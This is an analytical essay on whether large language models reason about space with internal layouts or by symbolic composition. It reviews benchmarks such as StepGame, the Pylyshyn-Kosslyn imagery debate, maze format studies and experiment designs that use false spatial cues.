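Finding a perfect map of the world in a model would not show how the model handles the item with A, B and C. Training stores geography in the model's parameters, and the name "Marseille" is enough to retrieve the city's location. The positions of A, B and C come only from the prompt, so the model has to construct their layout in its activations as it processes the description, and keep track of which object is where.

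An intermediate case is a new location in a familiar city. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models coordinates in Los Angeles or London and had them describe the surroundings. They scored the answers against descriptions from Airbnb listings. Without further training, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-9B scored below a description picked at random from the listings, and Gemma-4-12B scored only slightly above it. Style may explain part of this result, since listings tend to sound alike, but the result is consistent with the low probe scores for New York.

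After the models were trained further on the listings, the best format for the coordinates depended on the test. Coordinates written as text worked best for recalling places in the training data. In districts withheld from training, the models did better with a continuous numerical code that gives nearby places similar inputs. A model can therefore memorise what is at many locations without learning to infer what lies between them.

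Psychologists distinguish stored geography from described scenes too. Louwerse and Zwaan note that earlier studies of maps learned from text covered "local" settings such as convention centres, which the text described explicitly, while their own study covered "global" geography that readers pick up from articles on other subjects. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. An and colleagues tested newly described scenes and got a probe score of 0.37 for relative position, far below Llama-2-7B's score for world places. The models and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the lower score is more relevant to spatial puzzles. The probes for object positions in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* are also more relevant to these puzzles than the score for world places.

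A prompt can also set the two kinds of knowledge against each other:

> On this island, Paris is directly south of Marseille. Lyon is directly east of Paris, at the same distance. Where is Lyon from Marseille?

Lyon is north of Marseille in France, so a model that relies on its stored map should answer "north", but the correct answer for the island is "southeast". A model that builds a map of the island would get this right, but so would one that adds the two stated steps as symbols without forming a map.

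## The view that models reason correctly about space in symbols

A short program could solve the puzzle about Paris, Lyon and Marseille with no map and no knowledge of France. On the symbolic view, language models answer spatial questions in much the same way. A choice between "text cues" and "spatial representation" leaves out this possibility.

### Solving StepGame with rules

StepGame, which Shi, Zhang and Lipani published in 2022, is a set of puzzles like the one about A, B and C, with chains of up to ten relations. Crowdworkers wrote the sentence patterns, so the wording varies a lot. This item is in the same style, and its first and third sentences are adapted from real examples:

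> J is diagonally above B to the right at a 45-degree angle. E is to the right of B. E is the centre of a clock face, and H is between 2 and 3. Where is J from H?

Put J at (0, 0) and turn each sentence into a step:

B = (0, 0) + (−1, −1) = (−1, −1)

E = (−1, −1) + (1, 0) = (0, −1)

H = (0, −1) + (1, 1) = (1, 0)

The displacement from H to J is then (0, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 0), so J is left of H. The word "left" doesn't appear in the item, so a model can't produce the answer by repeating a word from the text.

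The rules have to include a count of the steps in each direction. Suppose A is right of B, B is right of C, and C is left of D. Adding the steps puts A one place to the right of D. A rule that tracked direction but not the number of steps would reduce "right, then right" to "right", cancel it against "left", and put A and D in the same place. Symbolic composition therefore works on StepGame only if the symbols include something like coordinates.

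In *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Hogg and Cohn tested a system designed by Yang, Ishay and Lee. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, only translates each sentence into a relation, and a logic program then adds the steps. On the original benchmark, this system had scored between 88 and 94 percent, depending on the length of the chain. But Li and colleagues found that 14 of the benchmark's 214 sentence patterns were wrong, for example because they reversed the two objects. More than half of the ten-step puzzles contained at least one bad sentence. After the researchers corrected or removed these sentences, the system answered 998 of 1,000 puzzles correctly.

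The researchers attribute the two remaining errors to GPT-3, which translated the clock-face sentence as "right" where the benchmark uses "upper right". In the item above, that mistake would move H to (1, −1) and change the answer to "up and to the left". But GPT-3's translation is defensible, because halfway between 2 and 3 on a clock is only 15 degrees above the horizontal, which is closer to "right" than to the diagonal. When the researchers replaced GPT-3 with a lookup table of sentence patterns, so that no language model was involved, the score was 100 percent.

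A perfect score on StepGame is therefore no evidence of a map, but it doesn't follow that language models use these rules when they work alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the corrected puzzles by number of steps. "Davinci" is the version of GPT-3 that did the translating.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci translates, logic program solves | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
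| Davinci alone | 77 | 42 | 26 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-4 alone | 100 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| GPT-4, writing out coordinates | – | 80 | 95 | 85 | 80 | 65 |
| GPT-4, finding the chain first, then coordinates | – | – | 85 | 90 | 90 | 95 |

Davinci mistranslated only 2 of 200 sentence patterns, so its trouble with long chains came from combining the relations, not from understanding the sentences. GPT-4 did much better when its prompt showed it how to pick the next relevant sentence, restate it as a simple relation and add the offset, as in the worked item. It was tested on only 20 puzzles of each length, but its correct answers on ten-step puzzles rose from 5 to 13 and then 19, which is too large a gain to be due to chance.

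When a language model writes out its calculation, the text is good evidence that it can solve spatial puzzles by symbolic composition. It is much weaker evidence about how a model solves them when it answers immediately. More frequent errors on longer descriptions could come from either a chain of inferences or an internal map built sentence by sentence.

### Pictures or propositions in the human mind

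In the debate about whether mental images are picture-like, Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) compared an image to a display that a computer program draws on a cathode-ray tube. They called these images "quasi-pictorial" because they depict things instead of describing them. Every part of a depiction stands for a part of the object, so the rear of an imagined car represents the rear of the car. A description can have parts that don't stand for any part of the object, such as the word "my" in "my car".

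Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment with a map of an imaginary island. Participants learned to draw the map, which had seven objects on it, such as a hut and a tree, then pictured it and focused on one object. When the experimenters named another object, the participants scanned across to it and pressed a button. The farther apart the objects were on the map, the longer this took. Distance didn't affect response times in a second group, who only had to say whether the named object was on the map and didn't have to consult the image. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that people use the image itself, and that it preserves distance.

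Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, argued that regular scanning times might reflect what people know about the world rather than the format of their images. People know that it takes longer to look across a greater distance, so when asked to imagine scanning a map, they reproduce what would happen if they scanned a real one. He compared this to a box that emits long and short pulses in a regular pattern. Studying the box's wiring wouldn't explain the pattern, because the pulses are Morse code and the regularity comes from English spelling.

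Pylyshyn defends what he calls the null hypothesis, that people reason with images in the same format as they reason about anything else, and that only the subject matter differs. He admits that in his "heart of hearts" he doesn't believe this, but he complains that nobody has said clearly how the formats would differ. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge can't explain all the findings and that evidence about the brain is crucial to settling the question.

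Pylyshyn's point about grids is the part of his argument that matters most for language models. Suppose a computer stores an image as a table of cells. Nothing in the computer requires a program to pass through cell (2, 2) on its way from (1, 1) to (3, 3), even though the table looks spatial when we print it. A programmer has to add that rule, and could just as well add it to a list of sentences. Pylyshyn concludes that only a physical surface is spatial in itself, and that anything else is a symbolic model of space.

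No ordinary language model could have a spatial format by that standard, because its activations are lists of numbers. The standard is too strict to be useful here, since stored coordinates can serve as a map if the model reuses them. It is still unsettled whether models reuse stored coordinates or combine the stated relations again for each question.

### Imagining an umbrella

Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989), in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, wanted to show that people can discover something new in a mental image. In the item that has become the standard example, people imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella.

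Many psychologists took success on such items as a sign of picture-like imagery, since the instructions never mention umbrellas. But Pylyshyn thought that recognizing the umbrella took only "an elementary inference", which is easy to write out. A D has a straight left side and a curved right side. Rotating it to the left moves the left side to the bottom and the right side to the top. The D becomes a dome with a flat base, and the J under it adds a shaft with a hooked end.

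In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave the task to language models. They used 12 of the original items, with clearer wording, and wrote 48 new ones, which the models can't have seen in training. One combines two lowercase o's, side by side and touching, with a third o on top and a v underneath. The result could be balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream. The 100 human participants heard 15 items each and weren't allowed to draw.

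Because many items have several reasonable answers, 376 other people rated how well each answer described a drawing of the finished figure, on a scale from 1 to 5. The authors' own ratings counted for half of the final score. People's answers averaged 2.85, compared with 3.13 for OpenAI's o3, 3.31 for o3-Pro, 3.35 for GPT-5 and 3.65 for Gemini 3 Pro.

McCarty and Morales say that all four models did significantly better than people, but o3 did not meet their own threshold for significance. They lowered the threshold from .05 to .0028 because they made 18 comparisons, and o3's p-value was .0067. The other three models met the threshold, but even their p-values may be too small, because the tests appear to count repeated runs of a model on the same 60 items as independent answers.

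The comparison with people is also unequal. The models had the instructions in front of them and could write at length before answering, while people had to hold the figure in their heads. This is a problem for any claim that models have better imaginations than people, but it matters much less for the claim that language can be enough to solve the task.

Two further results seem to support the symbolic view. GPT-5 scored lower the less it could reason, falling from 3.35 at the highest setting to 2.97, 2.53 and finally 2.04 at the minimal one. When o3 had to generate a picture at each step and take it into account, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77.

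We should expect the first result if the model solves the items by writing out inferences. But a model that updated an internal picture might also do better with more steps. The second result is even weaker evidence. McCarty and Morales point out that image generators often put parts together wrongly, and a bad drawing would mislead anyone. The result shows that those pictures didn't help o3, but not whether o3 has anything picture-like inside.

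A model could also use semantic association in the last step of the task, naming the figure. A model that misplaces the v might still guess "ice cream" from some circles and a point. McCarty and Morales answer that circles could be part of countless things, so a model has to assemble the shape to do well. They are probably right about their odder items, such as a computer mouse made from an S, a C, a line and a D, but these were also among the hardest.

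Pylyshyn describes figures that would make a stricter test. In experiments by Peter Slezak, people memorised shapes that look like something else when turned clockwise by 90 degrees. None of them could identify the rotated shape by imagining it, but they could draw the shape from memory, turn the paper and recognise it immediately. Slezak's *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?* also questions the methods behind the result of Finke and colleagues. If Pylyshyn is right about the umbrella, language models have solved a task that never required pictures. Their success supports his analysis of the task but doesn't show how people usually do it.

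There are signs that people solve these tasks differently from models. In a later abstract, *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, McCarty and Morales (2026) report that people and models made very different mistakes on many of the items, and warn that similar scores can come from different computations.

### Models that have seen pictures

The best models can take images as input, so their training included pictures. The umbrella results would be much stronger evidence for purely verbal reasoning if those models had learned only from text. McCarty and Morales therefore allow for a mixed explanation, in which a model reasons in a language-like format but draws on visual knowledge that it couldn't have got from text.

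The results from the open models tested don't settle the question. All the models scored below people. Qwen 3, which works only with text, averaged 1.58, and Qwen 3 VL, a related model trained on images, averaged 1.99, but the difference wasn't significant (p = .109). The low scores may simply mean that these models reason less well.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested the influence of images more directly. They averaged a model's internal representations of text and of images, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction v. Then they gave the model questions in text alone and removed that direction from its activations:

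h_new = h − (h · v)v

In Chameleon-7B, a small model trained on text and images together, this intervention lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following written directions, but raised it by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic expressions. Similar interventions in other image-trained models also harmed performance on StepGame, the benchmark that a logic program solves perfectly.

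So a model can use something connected with vision even when there is no picture and rules would be enough. This counts against the simplest symbolic view, on which a model treats spatial directions like any other logic puzzle. It isn't decisive, because adding up steps and evaluating logic expressions might depend on different activations anyway. The activation direction also wasn't purely spatial, since removing it partly disrupted long non-spatial tasks in which the model had to track 8 to 12 changes.

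The spatial ability doesn't come only from pictures either. Removing the direction found in Chameleon barely affected LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-only model. But when Zhang and colleagues took a direction from an image-trained Qwen model and removed it from Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned only from text, performance fell 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on logical ones. They think image training sometimes strengthens a structure that text has already produced, but they don't claim that the structure is like an image.

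Training on images doesn't guarantee that a model can mentally rotate an object. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) showed GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, a picture of stacked cubes and three alternatives, and asked which alternative couldn't be a rotation of the original. It was right half the time, compared with a third for guessing and about 79 percent for people.

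The researchers then gave the model a tool that stored each object in three dimensions and rotated it on command. Over ten runs, the model scored between 50 and 62.5 percent. It looked at the objects from various sides and described them in words, for instance as a "2×2 plate" with an extra cube, but never deliberately lined two of them up. When the tool could reset all the objects to one standard orientation, accuracy rose as high as 97.5 percent.

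Hayashi and Hirata conclude that models lack basic visual abilities, such as judging depth and small movements. That fits the symbolic view fairly well. Given the cubes' coordinates, a few lines of code could try all 24 rotations of a cube and find the odd one out. But here the model had to produce its own description from a picture, and rules can't correct the errors in a bad description.

### People without mental pictures

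Between 1 and 4 percent of people report having no conscious mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. According to the research that McCarty and Morales review, these people do almost as well as everyone else on spatial tasks, and they tend to say that they use verbal strategies. This suggests that the tasks don't require mental pictures.

One of the 100 participants in *Artificial Phantasia* had the lowest possible score on a standard questionnaire about the vividness of mental imagery but came fifth on the letter task. Seven people with extremely vivid imagery ranked from 18th to 94th. Across the whole group, vividness didn't predict performance (r = −0.17, p = .094). A single participant is weak evidence, but the lack of any advantage for people with vivid imagery suggests the task is a poor test of mental imagery.

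People with aphantasia don't necessarily think in sentences. They might have images that they aren't conscious of. In *What is aphantasia?*, Lorenzatti (2026) considers several other explanations of their reports, including that they use the relevant words differently or are mistaken about their own experience. Some researchers also distinguish object imagery, which covers how things look, from spatial imagery, which covers where they are. A person who had only spatial imagery could have a spatial representation of a room that was neither a picture nor a set of sentences.

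Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) interpret aphantasia this way in *The Missing Root*. They point out that people who are born blind also develop accurate spatial intuitions, through touch and movement. In their view, ordinary language models only guess at geometry in words and need an internal workspace for objects, without images. They added one to Qwen3-1.7B, a small text model. The workspace stores each object's position, rotation, size and shape as numbers, which the model updates as it reads.

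Magnan and Kozlowski block the model's access to all the earlier text before it answers, so that it can use only the stored objects. Otherwise, if a triangle at (−0.6, 0) moved 0.8 to the right, the model could work out that it was inside a cup at (0.2, 0) by calculating −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 from the text, without using the workspace. The researchers can also overwrite the stored objects with zeros or random values and check that the answers go wrong. An ordinary language model can still read the earlier text, so a correct answer about the cup could come from arithmetic alone.

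## What a gain from explicit spatial relations shows

Models often do better on spatial questions when the prompt explicitly states how places connect or where things are. Some researchers conclude that the models have no reliable layout of their own, since a model that had one shouldn't depend so much on how the prompt presents the layout. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this argument using mazes.

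They gave four models 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9 cells and asked for the shortest path between opposite corners. One format was an adjacency list, which names every pair of connected cells. The other was a grid of characters, with "#" for a wall and "." for an open space. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved in each format, both with a plain prompt and with a prompt to reason step by step.

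| Model and prompt | 5×5 list | 5×5 grid | 7×7 list | 7×7 grid | 9×9 list | 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, step by step | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 | 42 | 14 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, plain | 8 | 34 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5, step by step | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, step by step | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini, step by step | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

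According to the paper's abstract, Gemini scored 80–86 percent with lists on the three smaller sizes and 16–34 percent with grids. (Its 6×6 score with lists was actually 78.) But the advantage of lists depends on the prompt. With the plain prompt, Gemini did much worse with lists than with grids. GPT-5-mini showed no consistent difference between the two, even when it reasoned step by step.

The scoring may also have marked some correct answers wrong. A path counted only if it matched the stored solution exactly, although these mazes contain loops and can have several equally short paths. GPT-5-mini found the stored path for only 30 percent of the 5×5 mazes given as lists. Yet in one test on mazes of the same size and format, it correctly answered all four questions about each maze. Each question asked which of two places was closer along the maze's paths, which would be hard to answer so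 consistently without being able to find short paths.

### A small maze in both formats

Here is a 3×3 maze as a list. Each pair of numbers gives a cell's column and row, counting from zero at the top left. The start is (0,0) and the goal is (2,2).

```
(0,0)-(1,0)   (1,0)-(2,0)   (2,0)-(2,1)   (1,0)-(1,1)
(1,1)-(0,1)   (0,1)-(0,2)   (0,2)-(1,2)   (1,2)-(2,2)
```

And here is the same maze as a grid, with S for the start and E for the goal:

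```
S . . . .
# # . # .
. . . # .
. # # # #
. . . . E
```

With the list, a model can use breadth-first search, which finds everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on. The first step reaches (1,0). The second reaches (2,0) and (1,1), the third (2,1) and (0,1), the fourth (0,2), the fifth (1,2) and the sixth the goal. Tracing the steps backwards gives the path:

(0,0) → (1,0) → (1,1) → (0,1) → (0,2) → (1,2) → (2,2)

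None of this uses geometry. We could replace the nine coordinates with nine people's names, and the same search would find a chain of acquaintances from one person to another. Because the list already gives the connections between positions, graph search is enough to solve the task.

The grid leaves that conversion to the model. A language model receives the drawing as one long string, so the space below another space comes much later in the text. If the grid is w characters wide, and we ignore line breaks, the character in column x and row y is at position

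p = wy + x

Moving right adds 1 to p, and moving down adds w. A model that reads the grid has to do an equivalent calculation at every step, or learn to detect columns in text some other way. Drawn as above, a 9×9 maze also takes up 17×17 characters, so its path has different coordinates in the grid than in the list. Li, Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they converted one format into the other.

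When the researchers asked Gemini to compare distances in mazes given as lists, it wrote out breadth-first searches step by step, which is direct evidence that it used graph search. Graph search would also explain why lists were nearly useless to it with the plain prompt. Search requires a record of the cells already reached, and the model had nowhere to write one because that prompt asked for the path straight away.

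The researchers also argue that models lack an internal map because they don't reuse what they have worked out. They asked four questions about each maze, the last identical to the first, and Gemini wrote out its search again. But a person with a good map might also check the route twice. Claude did refer back to its earlier analysis, and at every maze size it was as accurate on the last question as on the first.

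In another test, the first two questions were supposed to help with the third, but the third asked about two distances that neither had required. GPT-5-mini's accuracy in that test fell to 4 percent on 9×9 mazes. Guessing true or false would score about 50 percent, so most of its answers were probably missing or unreadable.

Newer models read character grids much better. In *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 solved 82.2 percent of text-grid mazes in a single response and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 98.7 percent. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the mazes were different and any route to the exit within a move limit counted. But they show that grids aren't a general barrier for language models.

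### Three causes of a gain

An explicit relation can help a model for at least three reasons:

- **New information:** the prompt states a fact that the other version leaves out, such as where a door is.
- **Computation:** the fact already followed from the prompt, but the model would have had to work it out.
- **Format:** the facts and the work are the same, but the wording is more like what the model saw in training.

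The list and the grid should state the same spatial facts, so new information can't explain Gemini's gain. But the list both saves computation and uses a different format, and the maze study can't separate the effects of these two differences. The format could matter because lists of connected pairs may be more common in training text than mazes drawn with "#".

### When the prompt does the geometry

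Han, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) isolate computation much better in *Can Large Language Models Integrate Spatial Data?*, a study of street data. They gave models the coordinates of two lines on a map. In one task, the models had to decide whether a sidewalk ran alongside a road, and in the other, whether the two lines represented the same sidewalk. With coordinates alone and no examples, five models averaged 54.2 percent on the first task and 60.1 percent on the second.

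The researchers then tried two kinds of help. Verbal hints about what to consider, such as whether the lines were parallel, made little difference. Geometric features gave the models numbers for the smallest angle between the lines, the smallest distance and the amount of overlap. With these features, the best scores rose to 98.4 and 96.0 percent, both from Qwen-plus.

The features are calculated from the coordinates, so they add no information about the lines. The hints already specified which properties mattered. The features put the results of the calculation in the prompt, which left hardly any spatial work to do. Simple rules with fixed cut-offs, such as a maximum angle, scored as high as 99.0 and 96.2 percent using the same features.

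This doesn't mean that the models couldn't do the geometry, because in the main experiment they could write only ten tokens (words or word fragments), too few to calculate an angle. When three of the models could reason at length about 20 pairs, they named sensible properties but often calculated them wrongly. DeepSeek-R1 calculated well but drew poor conclusions. In one case it ruled out a sidewalk because the sidewalk started 23 metres west of the road's starting point, although two lines can run side by side without starting together.

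Adding a satellite image raised GPT-4o's score on the road task from 58.0 to 72.8 percent, while adding numerical features instead raised it to 94.8 percent. The image could contain facts that the coordinates lacked, so its smaller gain may come partly from new information. A larger gain therefore doesn't mean that the prompt contained more facts.

*Lost in the Grid* isolates an even simpler operation, which is finding the right cell. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a board, and what happens on a move depends on the next two cells. A wall blocks the player, for example, and so does a box with another box behind it. Three open models predicted the outcome correctly only 22 to 30 percent of the time from a text board, where guessing would score 20. When the researchers removed the board and simply said what the two cells contained, the same models scored 89 to 98 percent. They knew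 the rules but couldn't find the cells to apply them to. (Removing the board also made the prompt shorter, which may have helped a little.)

The same study shows why we shouldn't infer too much from such a failure. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, scored 22.3 percent on text boards without its reasoning mode and 85.7 percent with it, so it could find the cells when it reasoned first. A large gain from a cue can therefore mean either that the model can't do a step itself or only that it can't do the step without reasoning first.

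Sometimes the outside help does most of the navigation. In *Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026), a program moved along a maze's corridors and prompted the model for a choice only at junctions. The program also labeled each junction for the model and automatically retreated from dead ends. On 7×7 mazes, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 2 to 94 percent, and DeepSeek-V3's from 28 to 80 percent. Without the junction labels and automatic retreat, GPT-4o reached only 8 percent.

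The experiment doesn't show which of those two aids mattered. The automatic retreat alone could explain much of the gain, because these mazes have no loops. Anyone who backs out of each dead end and tries another branch will eventually reach the goal, even by choosing at random. GPT-4o's score would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the score of a random chooser given the same number of decisions.

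### The same facts in different words

Isolating the effect of format requires keeping the facts the same while changing how they are organised. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sword, Shield, and Achilles’ Heel*, tried this with descriptions of rooms, using 57,500 queries across four experiments. They tested ten models, ranging from Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) to ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5, on locating objects, judging directions, saying whether rooms were connected or reachable, and planning routes.

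Each scene came in three formats. The flat version was ordinary prose, the hierarchical version nested objects inside rooms and rooms inside regions, and the clustered version grouped places by function or proximity. Models of every size did worst with clustered descriptions. The other two formats affected small and large models differently. The researchers tested this first on ten simple scenes and then on scenes of increasing size.

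| Models | Simple scenes | Scenes with 6 to 14 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | Hierarchical better | Hierarchical better with 6 or 8 rooms, much worse with 14 |
| 8 to 32 billion | Flat catches up or overtakes | Almost no average difference |
| ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5 | Flat better | Almost no average difference |

The researchers suggest that headings help small models keep related facts together, until a large scene makes the headings too long, and that larger models can find the relations in prose. This is plausible, but the study measured only answers, so it doesn't show what happened inside the models. The evidence that the largest models did better with prose may also be weak, since the difference almost disappeared in the second experiment.

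This reversal seriously weakens the argument that a gain from added structure proves a model has no layout of its own. By that reasoning, a small model would lack a layout of a six-room house but have one of a fourteen-room house. It's much more likely that the difficulty of reading the description changed.

In the scenes with 14 rooms, hierarchical text worked best for questions about connections and reachability, while flat text worked best for questions about object locations and directions.

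The researchers also shortened the descriptions to half or a quarter of their length, supposedly without losing any spatial facts. The models still did fairly well in small scenes, but with ten or more rooms, accuracy fell sharply when less than half the text remained. However, the researchers advise keeping more text "to preserve critical connectivity signals", so the short versions may have lost some facts. The result shows how much repetition and full sentences help if no facts were lost, but otherwise it shows only that missing facts cause mistakes.

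In *GROKE* (2026), Shami, Dey and colleagues tested different text formats for real street maps by having Gemini-3 Pro follow written directions along 100 routes. The model reached the destination 63 percent of the time with JSON, a structured data format, 61 percent with prose, 40 percent with a list of arrows between places, and 10 percent with a character grid. However, the formats did not all contain the same information. The grid rounded every street's heading to north, east, south or west, while the JSON and prose versions gave the heading in degrees and labeled each street as going left, right or forward.

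The list of arrows may have had a different problem. In the paper's sample, three streets leaving one junction are all marked "Forward" at 208 degrees, but a later part of the sample puts one on the left and another on the right. If the real prompts had this error too, the low score is weak evidence about arrows as a format.

Exact numbers can also be less useful than vague words. *Lost in Aggregation* found a modest average advantage for coordinates over prose in small mazes (34 percent against 27), mostly because of one model, DeepSeek-V3. But in *When More Is Less* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, adding raw numbers for orientation and depth lowered accuracy for most models, by up to 9.2 percent, while giving the same cues in words raised it. The words contained less information than the numbers, so added information can't explain why they worked better.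 Familiar wording may explain it, but a phrase like "farther away" also does some of the work of interpreting a depth value for the model.

### Coordinates don't show the doors

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also compared two kinds of spatial fact. One prompt listed which rooms connected, and the other gave the rooms' coordinates but not their connections. Accuracy was 22 to 32 percentage points higher with connections in all three size groups of models. The researchers say that both prompts contained enough information to navigate, but that language models are better suited to connections.

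Coordinates are enough only if they show where it's possible to walk. In the small maze above, (2,1) is directly above the goal at (2,2), but there is a wall between them. Someone with only the coordinates would plan a route through the wall. Unless every pair of neighbouring rooms in the test had a door, the connections gave the models new information. With the connections, the models also didn't have to compare distances, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gap comes from a preference for one format.

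In their last experiment, the researchers kept the correct connections and gave each room a unique ID, but let different rooms share a name, such as "Bedroom". Accuracy fell most in the middle group of models, by just over 21 percentage points, or about 24 percent of its original level. This implies a drop from roughly 88 percent to 67 percent.

The loss suggests that models rely on room names even when the IDs are enough to tell the rooms apart. But duplicate names are ambiguous rather than false, so if a question mentions "the bedroom" without an ID, even a model with a perfect map couldn't determine which bedroom is meant.

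### When the model writes its own cues

In Spatial-Guided prompting, the model extracts the spatial relations itself, so the prompt gives it no new information about the scene. *FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) used this method on questions about frames of reference. For example, if a cat is to the right of a dog from the dog's perspective and the dog is facing the camera, the cat is on the left from the camera's perspective. Before answering, the model had to write down the type of direction, whether one object was inside the other, the approximate distance and whose perspective the sentence used. The prompt included four worked examples of this step.

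The fairest baseline is ordinary step-by-step reasoning, because the guided version also included it. The table shows accuracy on descriptions that state their perspective. Guessing among the four directions would score 25 percent.

| Model | Perspective in the question | No examples | Four examples | Step by step | Guided, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Camera | 64.2 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 85.8 |
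| GPT-4o | Object | 67.5 | 71.2 | 71.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | Camera | 66.9 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | Object | 59.0 | 62.7 | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| Llama3-70B | Camera | 42.6 | 41.9 | 51.5 | 45.0 |
| Llama3-70B | Object | 45.1 | 52.0 | 56.6 | 60.1 |

GPT-4o gained an average of seven points on questions asked from the camera's perspective, but its accuracy fell on some of them. When a description of two separate objects also used the camera's perspective, guidance raised accuracy from 81.7 to 97.9 percent. When the description used the object's perspective, accuracy fell from 76.1 to 72.2 percent. Qwen2-72B improved by the same amount in the first case, from 81.4 to 97.6 percent, but fell further in the second, from 57.4 to 42.5 percent.

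If the description and the question share a perspective, the correct answer is the direction word already in the description, so a model can answer by copying that word. If the perspectives differ, the model has to convert one into the other, and on camera questions the guidance made these two models worse at that. Their improvement on camera questions therefore came from the ones that required no change of perspective. Premsri and Kordjamshidi recognise that guidance works less well when the perspectives differ, but they describe it as improving spatial reasoning overall.

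### From a gain to a conclusion

Suppose we want to know whether a model has a spatial representation, and we find that explicit relations improve its answers. How much should that change our minds? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before × P(gain | representation) / P(gain | no representation)

A model without a spatial representation should benefit from explicit relations, because it can search or copy them. A model with a spatial representation should usually benefit too, because explicit relations can make it easier to build the layout from the prompt. Suppose the probability of a gain is 90 percent with a representation and 95 percent without one. Observing a gain would then move even odds that the model has a representation to about 0.95 to 1, so the gain is almost no evidence either way.

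Gemini could use a map equally well for mazes given as lists and as grids, yet still score much higher on lists. Let r be the chance that the model reads the maze into a correct layout, and u the chance that it then finds the right path. If u is 0.9 for both formats, then r = 0.95 for lists gives a score of about 86 percent, and r = 0.38 for grids gives about 34 percent. These values of r and u are invented to fit Gemini's 5×5 results. But a model that only searches lists of connections could produce the same two scores.

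How well people reason about space also depends on how a description presents the facts. Premsri and Kordjamshidi cite an experiment in which participants did better when spatial relations were based on their own position rather than on other objects. Few people would conclude from this that the participants had no mental layout. Most of us find "take the second left" easier to follow than a list of map coordinates, even in a neighbourhood we know well.

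The format gap counts against the strong claim that a model reliably builds the same layout from any equivalent description. Gemini-2.5-Flash clearly didn't do that with its mazes. But a model can be able to form spatial representations and still have difficulty doing so from some kinds of text. Li, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that models may encode spatial structure without using it consistently.

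A false cue is more informative than a true one. Take this description:

> The kitchen is directly east of the hall. The study is directly north of the kitchen. A visitor's note, which may be wrong, says that the study is northwest of the hall.

The first two sentences put the study northeast of the hall. The possible explanations predict different results once we compare three versions of the prompt: one without a note, one with a correct note, and one with the false note above.

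| What the model does | Accuracy with a true note | Accuracy with a false note |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the note | Rises | Falls, and the wrong answer is "northwest" |
| Works from the first two sentences | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Takes more care because there is a note | Rises | Rises |

If the gain persists when the note is false, it can't come from the relation in the note. It might come from the extra length or from the hint that something needs checking. The prompt needs to include a warning that the note may be wrong, because otherwise it contradicts itself and a model that follows the note hasn't made a mistake. Removing direction words from a scene would also test whether the model depends on stated relations, without introducing a contradiction.

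Some evidence of the first pattern comes from models that answer questions about pictures. In *Explainable and Resource-Efficient Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs for Decision-Critical Applications* (2026), an object detector supplied relations such as which object was on the left. On a test of exactly those relations, Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score, which penalizes both missed answers and false alarms, rose by 46 percent of its starting value. But with earlier versions of the prompt, models relied too much on the supplied relations, and accuracy fell when the detector was wrong. The researchers then told the models to treat the picture as the main evidence and the relations as advice.

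A model that ignores the false note has at least worked out the answer from the other sentences. It could have used symbols or an internal layout. Comparing coordinates with prose while recording a model's activations is one way to look for such a layout directly.

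## Whether answers survive when direction words are removed or contradicted

Researchers can add a false note containing a direction word to a description, or they can leave direction words out so that a model can't repeat them. The most detailed test that leaves them out uses scenes from an experiment on people's eye movements.

Spivey and Geng (2001), in *Oculomotor mechanisms activated by imagery and memory*, recorded where people looked while they imagined or remembered things that weren't in front of them. *Eye Movements During Comprehension of Spoken Scene Descriptions* (Spivey, Tyler and colleagues, 2000) describes the first experiment. Participants wore an eye tracker on a headband and faced a blank white screen while they listened to descriptions of scenes that unfolded upward, downward, leftward or rightward, and of a control scene with no particular direction. The upward description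 went from the doorman at the bottom of an apartment building to two people on the top floor.

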